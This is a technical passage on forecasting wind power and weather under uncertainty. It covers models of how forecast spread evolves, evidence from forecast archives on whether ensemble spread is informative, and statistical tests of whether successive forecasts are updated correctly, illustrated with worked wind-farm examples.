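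An owner who bought reserves in response would have been reacting to a change in the formula. A provider can reduce this problem by making the coefficients change smoothly with lead time, or by estimating them from more than 19 days of data.

### How much V moves by itself

The fitted wind values show how much of the change in uncertainty the owner could predict. Tankov and Tinsi use V = 0.032, b = 0.035 and ρ = 0.16 for a forecast issued a day ahead. The share of V resolved per hour is 0.16², or 2.6%. Over 24 hours at this rate, V should fall by 46%:

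0.032 × e^(−0.0256 × 24) ≈ 0.0173.

The expected decline is therefore 0.0147. For this version of the model, the variance of V after a time t is approximately

b² · V · (e^(−ρ²t) − e^(−2ρ²t)).

Its square root after 24 hours is 0.0031, so the random part of the change in V is about a fifth of the expected decline.

At the model's starting wind speed of 5.38 metres per second, the forecast's standard deviation would fall from 0.97 to about 0.71 metres per second. The random movement of V would shift the 0.71 by about 0.06 either way, or 9%. Changes in the expected wind speed, which the owner can see in the point forecast, would shift it by about 12%. The information that only V provides is therefore small, about the same size as the 10% by which the standard deviation of a 50-run ensemble varies by chance.

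The fitted model also makes widening very rare. The chance that V ever rises 10% above its starting value is about 0.5%, and the chance of a 20% rise is about 3 in 100,000. A ninefold rise, like the one in the wind farm example, is practically impossible. With these values, a trader who follows V gains mainly from knowing its predictable decline, and a fixed schedule could provide the same information.

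Temperature behaves differently in the model. Its variance near Paris was about 0.8 squared degrees a day ahead. With b = 0.719, the variance has about a 70% chance of rising by at least 10% at some point before the outcome, and about a 4% chance of doubling.

Tankov and Tinsi estimated b from outcomes, so the small value for wind doesn't prove that wind uncertainty is nearly predictable. The estimate is low because the errors in log wind speed looked almost normal once the model had allowed for each day's corrected variance. A more direct estimate would measure how far successive variances strayed from their expected decline. If they strayed much further than b = 0.035 allows, either the equation would be wrong or much of the movement would be noise from the ensemble and its correction.

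Even when b is low, V can start at different values on different days. If the day-ahead forecast has a standard deviation of 5 MWh on Monday and 15 MWh on Tuesday, the owner should still treat the two days differently. The low fitted value of b implies only that, once the day-ahead forecast is out, later changes in its spread will be mostly predictable.

### Updating a forecast with the day's measurements

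Another approach starts with a day-ahead forecast that covers every hour and how the hours depend on each other. As the day passes, the forecaster keeps only the futures that fit the measurements so far. Bölat, Palensky and Tindemans (2025), in *The Living Forecast*, do this for household electricity use and solar power.

A neural network produces their day-ahead forecast, which is a mixture of multivariate normal distributions. Each component describes one way the day might go, with an expected value for every hour and a covariance for every pair of hours. When new measurements arrive, the method gives more weight to the components that predicted them well. Within each component, it also shifts the forecasts for the remaining hours up or down according to their correlation with the hours already observed. Neither step requires running the network again.

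Within each component, the measured values affect the means but not the new covariance, just as the reading on a scale of known accuracy changes the estimate of how heavy a parcel is but not the uncertainty of that estimate. The overall spread depends on the measured values only through the components' weights.

Suppose the wind farm's day-ahead forecast has two components, a settled day with a 90% chance and an unsettled day with a 10% chance. Both have an expected noon output of 50 MWh, with standard deviations of 3 MWh and 15 MWh respectively, so the overall standard deviation at noon is 5.5 MWh. For an hour early in the morning, both components predict 40 MWh, with standard deviations of 2 MWh and 10 MWh. For simplicity, the example assumes that the morning output helps predict noon output only by indicating which type of day it is.

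| Measured in the morning | Chance of an unsettled day | Expected noon output | Standard deviation at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 50 MWh | 5.5 MWh |
| 41 MWh | 2% | 50 MWh | 3.8 MWh |
| 46 MWh | 63% | 50 MWh | 12.0 MWh |

A surprising measurement more than doubles the spread without changing the expected value. These updates automatically satisfy the variance identity because every forecast comes from the same joint distribution. In the Tankov-Tinsi model, the modeller specifies how V moves, whereas here V's movements follow from the day-ahead forecast and the measurements. They are therefore only as accurate as the joint distribution.

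Bölat and colleagues tested the method on a year of hourly data from 6,830 electricity customers in the Spanish province of Gipuzkoa and four years of data from 175 solar installations in Utrecht. Updating the day-ahead forecast improved its accuracy by up to 25%. For electricity use, the largest gains came in the hours just after the latest measurement. Updates around noon helped solar forecasts most, because early-morning output contains little information about the rest of the day.

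The paper uses the unchanged forecast as its baseline to isolate the effect of updating, so the results don't show whether the method beats a model trained specifically for intraday forecasts. The scores also combine improvements in the expected value and in the spread. The gains on real solar data were fairly modest, which the paper attributes to fast-moving clouds and uncertain weather forecasts.

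Conditioning on measurements would help the wind farm's owner only during the day being forecast. The method uses output measured on that day, so it can't update the forecast at 6 pm the evening before. It also doesn't use new weather forecasts, one of which caused the midnight widening in the example. A provider could build a new joint distribution whenever a new weather forecast arrived, but the variance identity would no longer be guaranteed to hold from one distribution to the next.

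### Modelling output around one fixed forecast

Ben Hammouda and colleagues model the farm's output instead of its forecast. They keep one day-ahead forecast curve and describe how actual output wanders around it. Let X be output as a share of capacity, p the forecast for the same moment, and p′ the slope of the forecast curve. Their equation is

dX = (p′ − θ(X − p)) dt + √(2αθ₀X(1 − X)) dB.

The term −θ(X − p) pulls output back towards the forecast at speed θ, which never falls below θ₀. The last term adds random shocks, with α setting their size. These shocks vanish when output is zero or at full capacity. The pull gets stronger when a steep forecast curve comes close to either limit, which helps keep output within its physical range.

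The equation comes from *Quantifying Uncertainty with a Derivative Tracking SDE Model* by Caballero, Kebaier and colleagues (2020), who fitted it to wind power in Uruguay. Many earlier models included the pull towards the forecast but not the slope p′, so their expected output lagged behind a changing forecast. For example, if θ₀ is 0.0933 per hour, the German value, and the forecast for a 100 MWh farm rises by 2 MWh every hour, the lag after 12 hours would be about 14 MWh. Caballero and colleagues prove that with the slope included, expected output that starts equal to the forecast stays equal to it.

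Ben Hammouda and colleagues estimated α = 0.012 from two years of wind output in the German grid region run by Amprion. If the forecast is constant and output starts on it, the variance of output after t hours is

(α / (1 + α)) · p(1 − p) · (1 − e^(−2θ₀(1 + α)t)).

For the 100 MWh farm and a forecast of 50 MWh, this gives a standard deviation of 2.3 MWh after one hour, 4.5 MWh after six and 5.4 MWh after 24. For a forecast of 90 MWh, the standard deviation after 24 hours is 3.2 MWh. A single farm would vary more, because the ups and downs of different farms partly cancel across a region.

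Modelling output directly is useful for settlement because the equation gives a path of output within the delivery hour, while the Tankov-Tinsi model gives a single value at the end of the hour. The random shocks also shrink near zero and full output, as they should.

In Ben Hammouda and colleagues' equation, the forecast curve, current output and the time left completely determine the spread, so it has no random path of its own. They use the same α for every day, so a settled day and a day with a badly timed front get the same spread if these three inputs match. They also leave out forecast revisions, so an owner using the equation at midnight could not respond to an ensemble that had just become three times as wide around the same 50 MWh.

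## Evidence from forecast archives on whether the spread is informative

The Paris forecasts covered less than a month, which is too short to show whether day-to-day changes in the spread provide information that the expected value lacks. A longer archive of forecasts and outcomes can show this. But finding that wider forecasts had larger errors isn't enough, because the user may already have known to expect larger errors from the expected value alone.

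### Three forecasts with the same expected value

A fair test scores three sets of predictive distributions for the same outcomes, with the same lead time and expected values, so any difference in their scores comes from the spread. The constant forecast uses the same spread every day, estimated from past errors. The mean-based forecast sets the spread from the expected value alone. The ensemble-based forecast also uses the scatter of that day's ensemble.

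An ensemble-based forecast can beat a constant one just because its spread follows the expected value. Only an improvement over the mean-based forecast shows that the ensemble's spread adds information.

In the invented example below, the wind farm has four equally common kinds of night. The ensemble-based provider knows the true standard deviation for each kind. The other two providers issue the correct blend of distributions for the nights they can't tell apart.

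| Kind of night | Expected output | Constant | Mean-based | Ensemble-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light wind, settled | 10 MWh | 8.4 MWh | 4.1 MWh | 3 MWh |
| Light wind, front due | 10 MWh | 8.4 MWh | 4.1 MWh | 5 MWh |
| Moderate wind, settled | 50 MWh | 8.4 MWh | 11.2 MWh | 5 MWh |
| Moderate wind, front due | 50 MWh | 8.4 MWh | 11.2 MWh | 15 MWh |
| Average CRPS (lower is better) | | 4.26 | 4.13 | 3.95 |

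Letting the spread follow the expected output lowers the CRPS by 3%, and using the ensemble lowers it by another 4%. These gains are modest even though the true spread varies fivefold, because most of the score comes from errors that remain even when the provider knows the spread exactly. If errors are normal and the true standard deviation varies by a fraction c around its average, knowing it lowers the average CRPS by a fraction of about c²/4. The gain is 1% when c is 20% and 0.06% when c is 5%.

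Meteorologists have often used a simpler measure, the correlation between the spread and the size of the error. This correlation is hard to interpret because a single error is a very noisy sign of how uncertain the forecast was. On the moderate-wind nights in the table, even the provider who knows the true spread would get a correlation of only about 0.5.

### The wind-power trap

Wind power forecasts can easily pass a careless version of this test. Suppose forecasts of wind speed always have a standard deviation of 1 metre per second. In the steep middle of the power curve, where an extra metre per second adds 15 MWh, the standard deviation of output is about 15 MWh. Near the top or bottom of the curve, where the same increase adds only 3 MWh, it is about 3 MWh.

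An archive from this farm would show a strong link between spread and error, although the uncertainty about the wind never changed. The ensemble-based forecast would easily beat the constant one, but an owner who knew the expected output could have worked out the spread without an ensemble.

This pattern is strong in real data. *Wind Power Forecasting with a Focus on Risk and Uncertainties* (Madsen, Zugno and colleagues, 2013) estimated how the 25% and 75% quantiles of wind power depend on several variables. The quantiles depended strongly on forecast output and less on lead time. Uncertainty was also somewhat higher in westerly winds, so a forecaster could improve on a mean-based spread by adding wind direction.

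*Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (Walz, Henzi and colleagues, 2022) shows how to build the mean-based forecast from an archive of single forecasts and outcomes. For every threshold, such as 40 MWh, the method estimates how the chance of an outcome below it depends on the forecast. The only condition is that a higher forecast never makes a low outcome more likely.

For example, suppose four past forecasts were 30, 45, 50 and 60 MWh, and output fell below 40 MWh after the first and third. The raw frequencies are 1, 0, 1 and 0. The rise from 0 to 1 breaks the condition, so the method averages those two values and gets 1, ½, ½ and 0. Repeating this for every threshold gives a full distribution for each forecast value. These distributions have the lowest average CRPS on the archive of any that meet the condition.

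The condition can't hold exactly if the distributions are normal and their spread changes with the forecast, because a wider distribution puts more probability at both extremes. Walz and colleagues consider this a minor problem because in practice the spread usually "varies mildly only". If a forecast's spread does vary only mildly, an ensemble has little variation in spread to predict.

### The French wind plant and the Paris averages

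Tankov and Tinsi plot forecasts of the French wind plant's output at a single production time. The expected output and the width of the interval both change from one forecast to the next, but the width doesn't closely follow the expected output. The power curve alone therefore seems unlikely to explain why the interval sometimes widens.

One sequence of forecasts can't show whether the widening was justified. Testing that requires many nights like the wind farm's, when the expected output stayed near 50 MWh. The widening was informative if the typical error was 15 MWh after wide midnight forecasts and 5 MWh after narrow ones, but it was noise if the typical error was about 11 MWh after both.

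For this purpose, the Paris archive provides only the average widths of the 90% intervals, in metres per second for wind and degrees Celsius for temperature.

| Lead time | Wind, 1–21 January | Wind, 22–31 January | Temperature, 1–21 January | Temperature, 22–31 January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 2.57 | 2.54 | 2.61 | 2.59 |
| 24 hours | 2.87 | 2.80 | 2.92 | 2.75 |
| 36 hours | 3.38 | 3.38 | 3.30 | 3.06 |
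| 48 hours | 3.63 | 3.25 | 3.59 | 2.96 |

In the first period, which includes the training data, the intervals narrow steadily as the outcome approaches. The unexpected ordering at 36 and 48 hours in the test period arose because the 48-hour intervals were narrower than in the first period, by 10% for wind and 18% for temperature. The 36-hour wind intervals barely changed because their formula gives the ensemble's variance little weight.

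For wind, that weight falls from 0.77 at 12 hours to 0.49 and then 0.16 at 36 hours, before rising to 0.80 at 48 hours. For temperature, it falls from 1.72 to 0.92 and then 0.47, before rising to 0.91. There is no obvious physical reason for the spread to be nearly useless at 36 hours and valuable again at 48. The short training period is a more likely explanation.

In a ten-day test at one site, Tankov and Tinsi also found that every outcome fell inside the 90% interval, and that the forecasts were closest to the outcomes when the interval was narrow. This is encouraging, but the test is too small to separate the ensemble's contribution from that of the expected value.

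### An early result against the spread

The statistician Stephen Jewson compared constant and ensemble-based spreads directly, using ECMWF forecasts of the daily average temperature at London's Heathrow airport for every day of 2002. In *Moment based methods for ensemble assessment and calibration* (2003), all the forecasts corrected the ensemble mean by linear regression, and they differed in how they set the standard deviation:

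| Standard deviation | Result |
|---|---|
| A constant | Better than the seasonal average at all lead times |
| The ensemble's own spread | Worse than the seasonal average one and two days ahead |
| The ensemble's spread times a constant | Generally worse than using a constant alone |
| A constant plus a multiple of the ensemble's spread | Slightly better than a constant on the data used for fitting, no better on new data |

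Multiplying the spread by a constant failed because the ensemble was too narrow on average but its width changed too much from day to day. A factor large enough to correct the average width made the daily changes even larger. Jewson corrected the two separately by also adding a constant. The best fit shrank the daily changes to about 0.6 times their original size at most lead times.

In *Probabilistic temperature forecasting*, Jewson (2004) found a statistically significant link between spread and error up to ten days ahead, but the corrected standard deviation varied by only 5–20% of its average level. By the c²/4 rule, even a perfectly accurate spread that varied this little would improve the CRPS by at most 1%. Jewson also scored the forecasts by their likelihood, the probability they had given to the observed temperatures, and again found only a tiny benefit. The ensemble mean was far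 more useful than the spread.

The variation may have been small because the uncertainty of temperature forecasts at Heathrow was nearly constant, or because the ensemble didn't capture large changes in it. Jewson couldn't tell which was true. If the ensemble missed such changes, a better one could still make the spread useful.

The archive was also too small to detect a modest benefit on new data. Jewson fitted the forecasts on one half of the year and scored them on the other, which left about 180 days for each test. If the true standard deviation varies by 10%, errors are normal and days are independent, the likelihood gain takes about 800 days to reach two standard errors. Testing whether the spread has any link to the errors takes about a quarter as many days, so a study can find a significant link without having enough data to detect the gain.

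Jewson's study did not test the mean-based forecast, so even a clear gain from using the ensemble spread would have needed a further test. Still, the ensemble spread did not beat even a constant spread, which is a serious result for temperature at that one airport. Jewson adds in *Probabilistic forecasts of temperature* (2004) that the spread might be more useful to someone who cares mainly about extreme temperatures. The result could also differ for precipitation, and the ECMWF ensemble has changed a great deal since 2002.

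### What current ensembles show

More recent archives show clearer links between spread and error. *CW3E's West-WRF 200-member Ensemble* (2024) describes a regional weather ensemble with four times as many members as the one behind the Paris forecasts. It groups precipitation forecasts by spread and compares each group's spread with its average error. One and three days ahead, the errors were larger than the spread. Six days ahead, the two nearly matched across the groups, so forecasts with a wider spread had larger errors.

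Rainfall forecasts have a similar problem to wind-power forecasts. A forecast of 2 mm can be at most 2 mm too high, while a forecast of 80 mm can miss by tens of millimetres in either direction. Grouping forecasts by spread therefore also tends to group them by expected rainfall. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to compare wide and narrow forecasts with the same expected amount.

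Ensembles from machine-learning models can also be too narrow. *Xaurora* (2026) widens such an ensemble by an amount that depends on the variable, the spatial scale and the lead time. This correction improved the CRPS by up to 15% for temperature two metres above the ground, with the largest gains at short lead times. Because the correction didn't depend on how uncertain a particular day was, the improvement came from getting the usual width right. It was far larger than the 1% that perfect knowledge of a 20% variation in spread could add.

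*Tyche* (2026) compares maps of spread and error for five-day forecasts from another machine-learned ensemble, and finds that they match closely in stormy regions such as the Southern Ocean. But some regions are harder to forecast than others all year round, so a fixed map of past errors would also match to some extent. The better test is whether the spread at one place is larger on days when the errors there are larger.

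The mean-based method has done well in a recent comparison. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) evaluates several ways to get predictive distributions from Pangu-Weather, a machine-learned model that produces a single forecast. The benchmark was ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. One method runs the model many times from starting conditions with random noise added. Another, EasyUQ, uses only the value of the single forecast, and it gave the best overall results.

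This shows that a good forecast can have a competitive predictive distribution without an ensemble, but not that the spread of ECMWF's ensemble is uninformative, because Pangu-Weather's expected values differ from ECMWF's and may be more accurate. Adding random noise at every grid point is also a crude way to make an ensemble. A cleaner test would apply EasyUQ to the mean of ECMWF's ensemble and then add that ensemble's spread.

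The mean-based forecast must also be fitted to earlier data. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) fits EasyUQ to the same period that it scores. This is reasonable for comparing the potential of different models, but here it would give the mean-based forecast an unfair advantage over an ensemble that forecasters had to issue in advance.

These results support using ensembles after correcting their average width. They do not establish how much information the daily changes in spread add beyond the expected value.

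### Right on average, wrong on the day

Forecasting centres often check an ensemble by comparing its average variance with the average squared error of its mean. The two should be equal, apart from a small adjustment for the number of members. But this check doesn't test whether the spread is larger on nights when the forecast is more uncertain. A provider could randomly assign a spread of 5 MWh to half of all nights and 15 MWh to the other half, and still pass if the average variance was right.

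Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?*, show that an ensemble can pass for a less obvious reason. After the adjustment for ensemble size, the expected difference between the average variance and the average squared error is

−B² + (Vₓ − Vᵧ) − 2(Cₓₓ − Cₓᵧ).

B is the average bias. Vₓ is how much a single ensemble member varies over the archive, and Vᵧ is how much the actual weather varies. Cₓₓ is the covariance between two members, and Cₓᵧ is the covariance between a member and the actual weather. For a reliable ensemble, B and each bracket are zero. But the total can also be zero for an unreliable ensemble if its errors cancel.

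In one of their simulations, the ensemble has no bias, Vₓ is 4, Vᵧ is 1, Cₓₓ is 3.3 and Cₓᵧ is 1.8. The second term is 3 and the third is −3, so the check finds nothing wrong. If the numbers describe temperatures in degrees Celsius relative to the seasonal normal, and the ensemble is large, the forecasts on different days look like this:

| Ensemble mean | Ensemble's standard deviation | Average actual temperature | Typical error of the ensemble mean |
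|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 0.84 °C | 0 °C | 0.13 °C |
| +2 °C | 0.84 °C | +1.1 °C | 0.92 °C |
| +4 °C | 0.84 °C | +2.2 °C | 1.82 °C |

The ensemble's spread is six times the typical error on ordinary days and less than half of it on very warm days. Averaged over all days, the spread exactly equals the typical error. The rank histogram, which counts how often the outcome falls between each pair of neighbouring members, is also flat, and forecasters usually take that as a sign of a reliable ensemble.

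The same checks can lead forecasters to widen an ensemble that they should narrow. In another simulation, the members again vary twice as much as the actual weather, but the correlation between two members equals the correlation between a member and the outcome. The ensemble's standard deviation is 0.63 and its typical error is 1, so it looks too narrow. Halving every member's departure from normal reduces both figures to 0.32. Adding random noise until the spread matched the error would leave the forecast three times too wide.

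Dirkson and Buehner also found such cancellation in Canada's operational ensemble, in five-day summer temperature forecasts over the southeastern United States. Individual members varied too much, but after bias correction the average spread matched the error and the rank histogram was nearly flat. The ensemble still gave too high a probability of temperatures in the warmest 5%.

They propose checking the average, the variance and the correlations separately. It would also help a wind farm's owner to group past forecasts by both expected output and spread, and compare the errors within each group. Jewson, and later Tankov and Tinsi, corrected the ensemble mean by regression. In the simulated temperature example, this correction removes the error by multiplying each departure from normal by 0.55, but it can't make a randomly labelled spread informative.

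### Economic forecasts

Economists usually lack ensembles, but they have decades of survey forecasts. Clark, McCracken and Mertens (2020), in *Modeling Time-Varying Uncertainty of Multiple-Horizon Forecast Errors*, studied point forecasts from sources such as the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. Like the MMFE, their model builds the error at each lead time from successive forecast revisions, but it lets the variance of those revisions change over time. Its estimates of uncertainty were more accurate than those from methods with a constant variance.

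This model estimates spread from the size of recent errors and revisions, so a few quarters of large surprises widen the forecast distribution even if expected growth stays the same. A wind farm's owner could try the same approach without an ensemble, although the size of errors may be harder to predict from one night to the next than from one quarter to the next.

Uncertainty about economic growth also tends to rise when expected growth falls. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2019), in *Vulnerable Growth*, found that worsening financial conditions in the United States coincide with lower expected growth and higher volatility. The lower quantiles of growth therefore vary a lot, while the upper ones stay fairly stable.

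Suppose the 95% quantile stays at 5% growth while expected growth falls from 2.5% to 0.5%. If the distribution is symmetric, the 5% quantile falls from 0% to −4%, and the interval widens from 5 to 9 percentage points. A government planning for a recession needs to know that lower tail, but if the pattern were always this regular, it could work out the tail from expected growth, just as a wind farm's owner can work out much of the spread from the power curve. A test of whether financial conditions are a guide to uncertainty would therefore need to compare them with a forecast based only on expected growth.

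### From scores to decisions

A small improvement in the CRPS can matter a lot to some users and not at all to others. Suppose the wind farm's standard deviation is 8 MWh on half of all nights and 12 MWh on the other half, which is 20% either side of the 10 MWh average. Knowing which kind of night is coming lowers the CRPS by about 1%. With the earlier charges of €30 and €10 per MWh, it also lowers the expected imbalance cost by about 1%, from €128 to €127 an hour.

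An owner with a 1% limit on shortages gains more from using the spread. A reserve that followed the spread would average 23 MWh. A fixed reserve would be about 25 MWh, and the chance of a shortage would still reach 1.9% on the less certain nights. An owner who pays a charge on the squared error would gain nothing.

A forecast archive can't show which of these owners a provider is serving. The archive also usually lacks the prices at which an owner could have traded after each update, the fees, and the amount of energy for sale. If prices rise whenever forecasts for the whole region become more uncertain, an owner may learn of the risk in time but find that protection costs more than it saves.

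## Statistical tests of whether forecasts are updated correctly

An owner who buys back 10 MWh at midnight because the forecast interval has widened pays for the trade even if the risk hasn't grown. Comparing spread with error at each lead time shows whether midnight forecasts are reasonable as a group, but not whether the provider was right to change the 6 pm forecast to the midnight one. Testing that revision requires the whole fixed-event sequence, which is the series of forecasts made at different times for the same event.

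### Revisions that predict the next revision

*Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) introduced the standard test for point forecasts. A forecast is weakly efficient if it uses all the information in the forecasts before it. In that case, its revisions average zero and are uncorrelated with earlier revisions. If one increase tended to follow another, the provider should have raised the forecast further the first time.

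Suppose news at 6 pm raises the best forecast of noon output from 50 to 60 MWh, and no more news arrives. A provider who moves only halfway towards the best forecast at each update issues 55, 57.5 and 58.75 MWh. The revisions are +5, +2.5 and +1.25, so each can be predicted from the one before. If roughly the same amount of news arrives before every update, this smoothing produces a correlation of about 0.5 between successive revisions. An owner who knew about the smoothing could undo it by adding the latest revision to the forecast again, which gives 55 + 5 = 60 MWh at 6 pm.

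Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices and found positively correlated revisions in 50 of 51 tests. Forecasters would produce this pattern if they smoothed their forecasts or if they were slow to take in news.

A single event rarely has enough forecasts for a useful test. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) therefore pools revisions across events to make the test more powerful. A wind farm's owner could pool many nights in the same way, but shouldn't count neighbouring hours as independent evidence, because the same new weather information changes the forecasts for all of them.

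The test does not measure the spread, so it does not detect the tripling at midnight. The forecaster in Wilkinson and Ferro's example who doubles the standard deviation of every shock would also pass.

One remedy is to compare the squared revisions with the fall in the stated variance. By the variance identity, the two are equal on average when the forecast is updated correctly. In the doubled-spread example, the squared revision to the mean averages 1 per shock, while the stated variance falls by 4. An owner who kept both records would see that the forecast moves too little for the fall in its stated variance.

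Augenblick and Rabin prove that no sequence of expected values, however volatile, is evidence of a mistake unless the variance of the outcome, or at least its range, is known. A forecast that jumps between 10 and 90 ten times could be ordinary if the outcome can run into the thousands, but it would be very suspicious for a farm with a capacity of 100 MWh. If the first forecast is 10 MWh, the variance is at most 900, while the squares of ten 80 MWh jumps add up to 64,000. A correct forecaster would produce that much movement at most 1.4% of the time.

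### Ranks between successive forecasts

Wilkinson and Ferro's test uses the whole distribution. The owner draws a random value from the midnight forecast and finds its rank in the 6 pm forecast, meaning the probability that the 6 pm forecast gave to lower values. The owner then ranks a draw from the 6 am forecast in the midnight forecast, and so on. In the last forecast, the owner ranks the measured output instead of a random draw.

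If the provider updates correctly, the possible midnight forecasts average to the 6 pm forecast. A draw from the midnight forecast then has the same distribution as a draw from the 6 pm forecast, so its rank within the 6 pm forecast is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The ranks should also be independent of each other. Standard tests exist for both properties, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for uniformity.

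Suppose the standard deviation of the forecast rises from 5 MWh at 6 pm to 15 MWh at midnight, and the draw from the midnight forecast is 62 MWh. The 6 pm forecast gave a 99.2% chance of a value below 62 MWh, so the rank is 0.992. Extreme ranks are common when a forecast widens this much, and 58% of draws from the midnight forecast would fall in the top 5% or bottom 5% of the 6 pm forecast. If the standard deviation had instead narrowed to 3 MWh, only 0.6% would.

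One extreme rank therefore doesn't indicate a fault, but over many nights 10% of ranks should be extreme. If the provider kept the forecast centred on 50 MWh but widened it to 15 MWh on three nights in ten and narrowed it to 3 MWh on the others, 18% of ranks would be extreme. About 60 independent nights would be enough to put that share two standard errors above 10%.

In the doubled-spread example, the ranks crowd towards the middle. The owner can notice this more easily when less uncertainty remains. With five shocks to come, 7.4% of ranks fall in the top or bottom 5% of the earlier forecast. With two to come, the figure is 3.7%, and for the last forecast, which the owner compares with the outcome, it is 0.1%. An owner who only counted extreme ranks would need about 550 nights to see the fault with five shocks to come and about 90 with two.

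Smoothing makes each forecast revision depend on the previous one. If the provider has raised the forecast by 5 MWh but is only halfway to the best value, and the next revision closes half of the remaining gap, the next forecast will be 2.5 MWh higher on average. With standard deviations of about 10 MWh, the next rank then averages about 0.57 instead of 0.5.

The test relies on Wilkinson and Ferro's proof that a sequence of forecasts is calibrated if and only if every rank is uniform and independent of all the forecasts issued up to that point. Calibrated here means that the forecast distributions form a martingale that ends in the outcome.

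### Checking the nights that matter

The equivalence lets the owner separately test the nights when the forecast became less certain. If each forecast is correct given the earlier ones, it must also be correct on nights when the standard deviation has just jumped from 5 to 15 MWh. Output should fall outside the midnight forecast's 80% interval (31 to 69 MWh) on one in five of those nights.

If the widening was a mistake and the true standard deviation was still 5 MWh, output would almost never fall outside that interval. A correct forecaster has only a 4% chance of going 14 such nights without a miss, so 14 nights without one would be fairly strong evidence that the widening was a mistake. A correct forecast can widen this much on at most one evening in nine, so collecting 14 of these nights would take about four months or longer.

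A milder exaggeration takes far more data to detect. If the true standard deviation were 12 MWh, output would fall outside the interval on 11% of wide nights. The owner would need nearly 80 wide nights, or about two years of forecasts, to tell 11% from 20%, and many providers will have changed their model by then.

### Faults the ranks miss

Wilkinson and Ferro construct a sequence of three forecasts that is not calibrated, even though the ranks between the first and second, and between the second and third, are uniform and independent. The fault appears only when they rank draws from the third forecast within the first. The practical test misses it because it checks only whether the ranks are independent of each other, while the equivalence also requires them to be independent of the earlier forecasts. The owner can therefore also compare the 6 pm forecast directly with the 6 am one, or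 check whether earlier forecasts help to predict the ranks.

The test also mainly checks whether the forecasts are consistent with each other. Only the last rank uses the measured output. If the provider accidentally sent a well-updated sequence for a farm in another country, the other ranks would still look right, and a test that pools all the ranks could easily pass. The owner should therefore look at the last rank separately. Because the other ranks don't use the outcome, the owner can also test forecasts for which no measurements exist. A failure would then show that the forecasts can't be calibrated for any outcome.

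A provider who issued the same seasonal distribution at every update would also pass, since calibration doesn't measure how informative a forecast is.

Wilkinson and Ferro did not apply the test to real forecasts. They also left open how to construct a full distribution from a forecast that doesn't provide one, a choice that matters for wind providers who send only a few quantiles.

The random draws add noise, which the owner can avoid by following a quantile instead. The 10% quantile at 6 pm was 43.6 MWh. The midnight forecast gives a 33% chance of output below that level, but would have given 1.6% if its standard deviation were 3 MWh. Over many nights, the midnight probability should average 10% if the forecasts are updated correctly.

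### The movement of a threshold probability

Foster and Stine fix one threshold for the whole sequence and follow the probability p that the outcome will be below it. If the first forecast gives it a probability of π, the squared changes should satisfy

E[Σ (pₜ − pₜ₋₁)²] = π(1 − π),

where the last p is 1 if the outcome is below the threshold and 0 otherwise. A higher average means excess volatility, or forecasts that change more than the news justifies.

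In the first table, the chance of producing less than 40 MWh goes from 15.9% to 2.3%, then to 25.2%, then to 0.04%, and finally to zero if the farm delivers 47 MWh. The squared changes add up to 0.135, almost exactly the expected 0.134. This close match is a coincidence, because the total for a single sequence can be far from the average. If the farm had delivered 38 MWh, the total would have been 1.13.

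If every night looked like the first version, the provider would pass this check even though the noon forecast always overstated the risk. Foster and Stine therefore also check calibration by plotting later probabilities against earlier ones. The points should cluster around the diagonal.

The choice of threshold matters a great deal when testing the spread. With a threshold of 50 MWh, all four forecasts in the table give a probability of 50%, and the result would be the same however much the spread changed at each update. An owner worried about shortfalls should choose a threshold well below the expected output, and preferably more than one.

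Foster and Stine tried the check on 4,622 professional basketball games, with the score recorded every 15 seconds. They fitted two simple models to three seasons and tested them on the 1,161 games of a fourth. The forecasts for each game start at 50%, before the model is given the home team, so the squared changes over a game should add up to 0.25 on average.

| Forecast of the winner | Average movement (target 0.25) | Mean squared error |
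|---|---|---|
| Score difference only | 0.437 | 0.1649 |
| Score difference weighted by time played | 0.377 | 0.1598 |
| Second model after filtering | 0.253 | 0.1589 |

The first model treats a five-point lead in the first quarter like a five-point lead with ten seconds left, so it overreacts to early scores. The filter in the last row splits each forecast into the contributions of successive pieces of news. It then gives each piece one fixed weight, the average of its weights in all forecasts from the time the news arrives. This removed nearly all the excess movement but lowered the error by only about 0.6%, so a large fault in updating can have very little effect on an accuracy score.

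The basketball models were deliberately simple, so we can infer little about professional forecasts from their excess volatility. Games are also nearly independent of one another, and Foster and Stine don't explain how to judge significance when sequences are related, as they are for wind farms under the same weather or products in the same shop.

In *MQTransformer* (2022, first released in 2020), Amazon researchers Eisenach, Patel and Madeka applied the check on a much larger scale, to forecasts of weekly demand for about two million products up to a year ahead. They wanted steady forecasts partly because needless changes are costly for suppliers. Their neural network used its own earlier forecasts for the same week, and the demand observed since, to learn from its errors. It was more accurate than the previous network and cut excess volatility by 67% for forecasts of the median and by 95%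 for forecasts of the 90% quantile. None of the networks they tested reached the ideal. Because the networks issued only those two quantiles, the researchers had to fit a gamma distribution to get the probabilities, and a poor fit could itself create some apparent movement.

Sampling noise can do the same. If the provider takes the probability of falling below 40 MWh as the share of 50 ensemble runs that do, random differences between the sets of runs add about 0.005 to the total, or 4% of its expected value, at each update while the probability is near 16%.

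### Movement against uncertainty reduction

Augenblick and Rabin use the same squared changes but compare them with the fall in p(1 − p), the variance of a yes/no outcome. The two should be equal on average over any part of the sequence, so the owner doesn't have to wait for the outcome. For a single update, the excess of movement over uncertainty reduction is

(2pₜ − 1)(pₜ − pₜ₊₁).

When the chance of producing less than 40 MWh rises from 2.3% at 6 pm to 25.2% at midnight, the excess movement is +0.22. When it falls from 2.3% to almost zero, the excess movement is −0.02. It therefore takes about ten such falls to offset one such rise. A provider whose forecasts rise like this every third evening would soon show positive excess movement on average.

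The formula also shows that the test detects a tendency to drift back towards 50%. Changes that start at exactly 50% always contribute zero, so if a forecaster moved from 50% to 75% every time, the test would not detect a problem, even though the forecaster should have started higher.

In simple models of how people learn, forecasts move too much when people overreact to news or give too little weight to earlier information, and too little when they underreact. A single sequence of forecasts can move enough to suggest incorrect updating. If the sequence starts at 50% and runs until the outcome is known, a correct forecaster has at most a 5% chance of a total movement above 2.69. Low movement in a single sequence is never grounds for suspicion, because there may have been no news.

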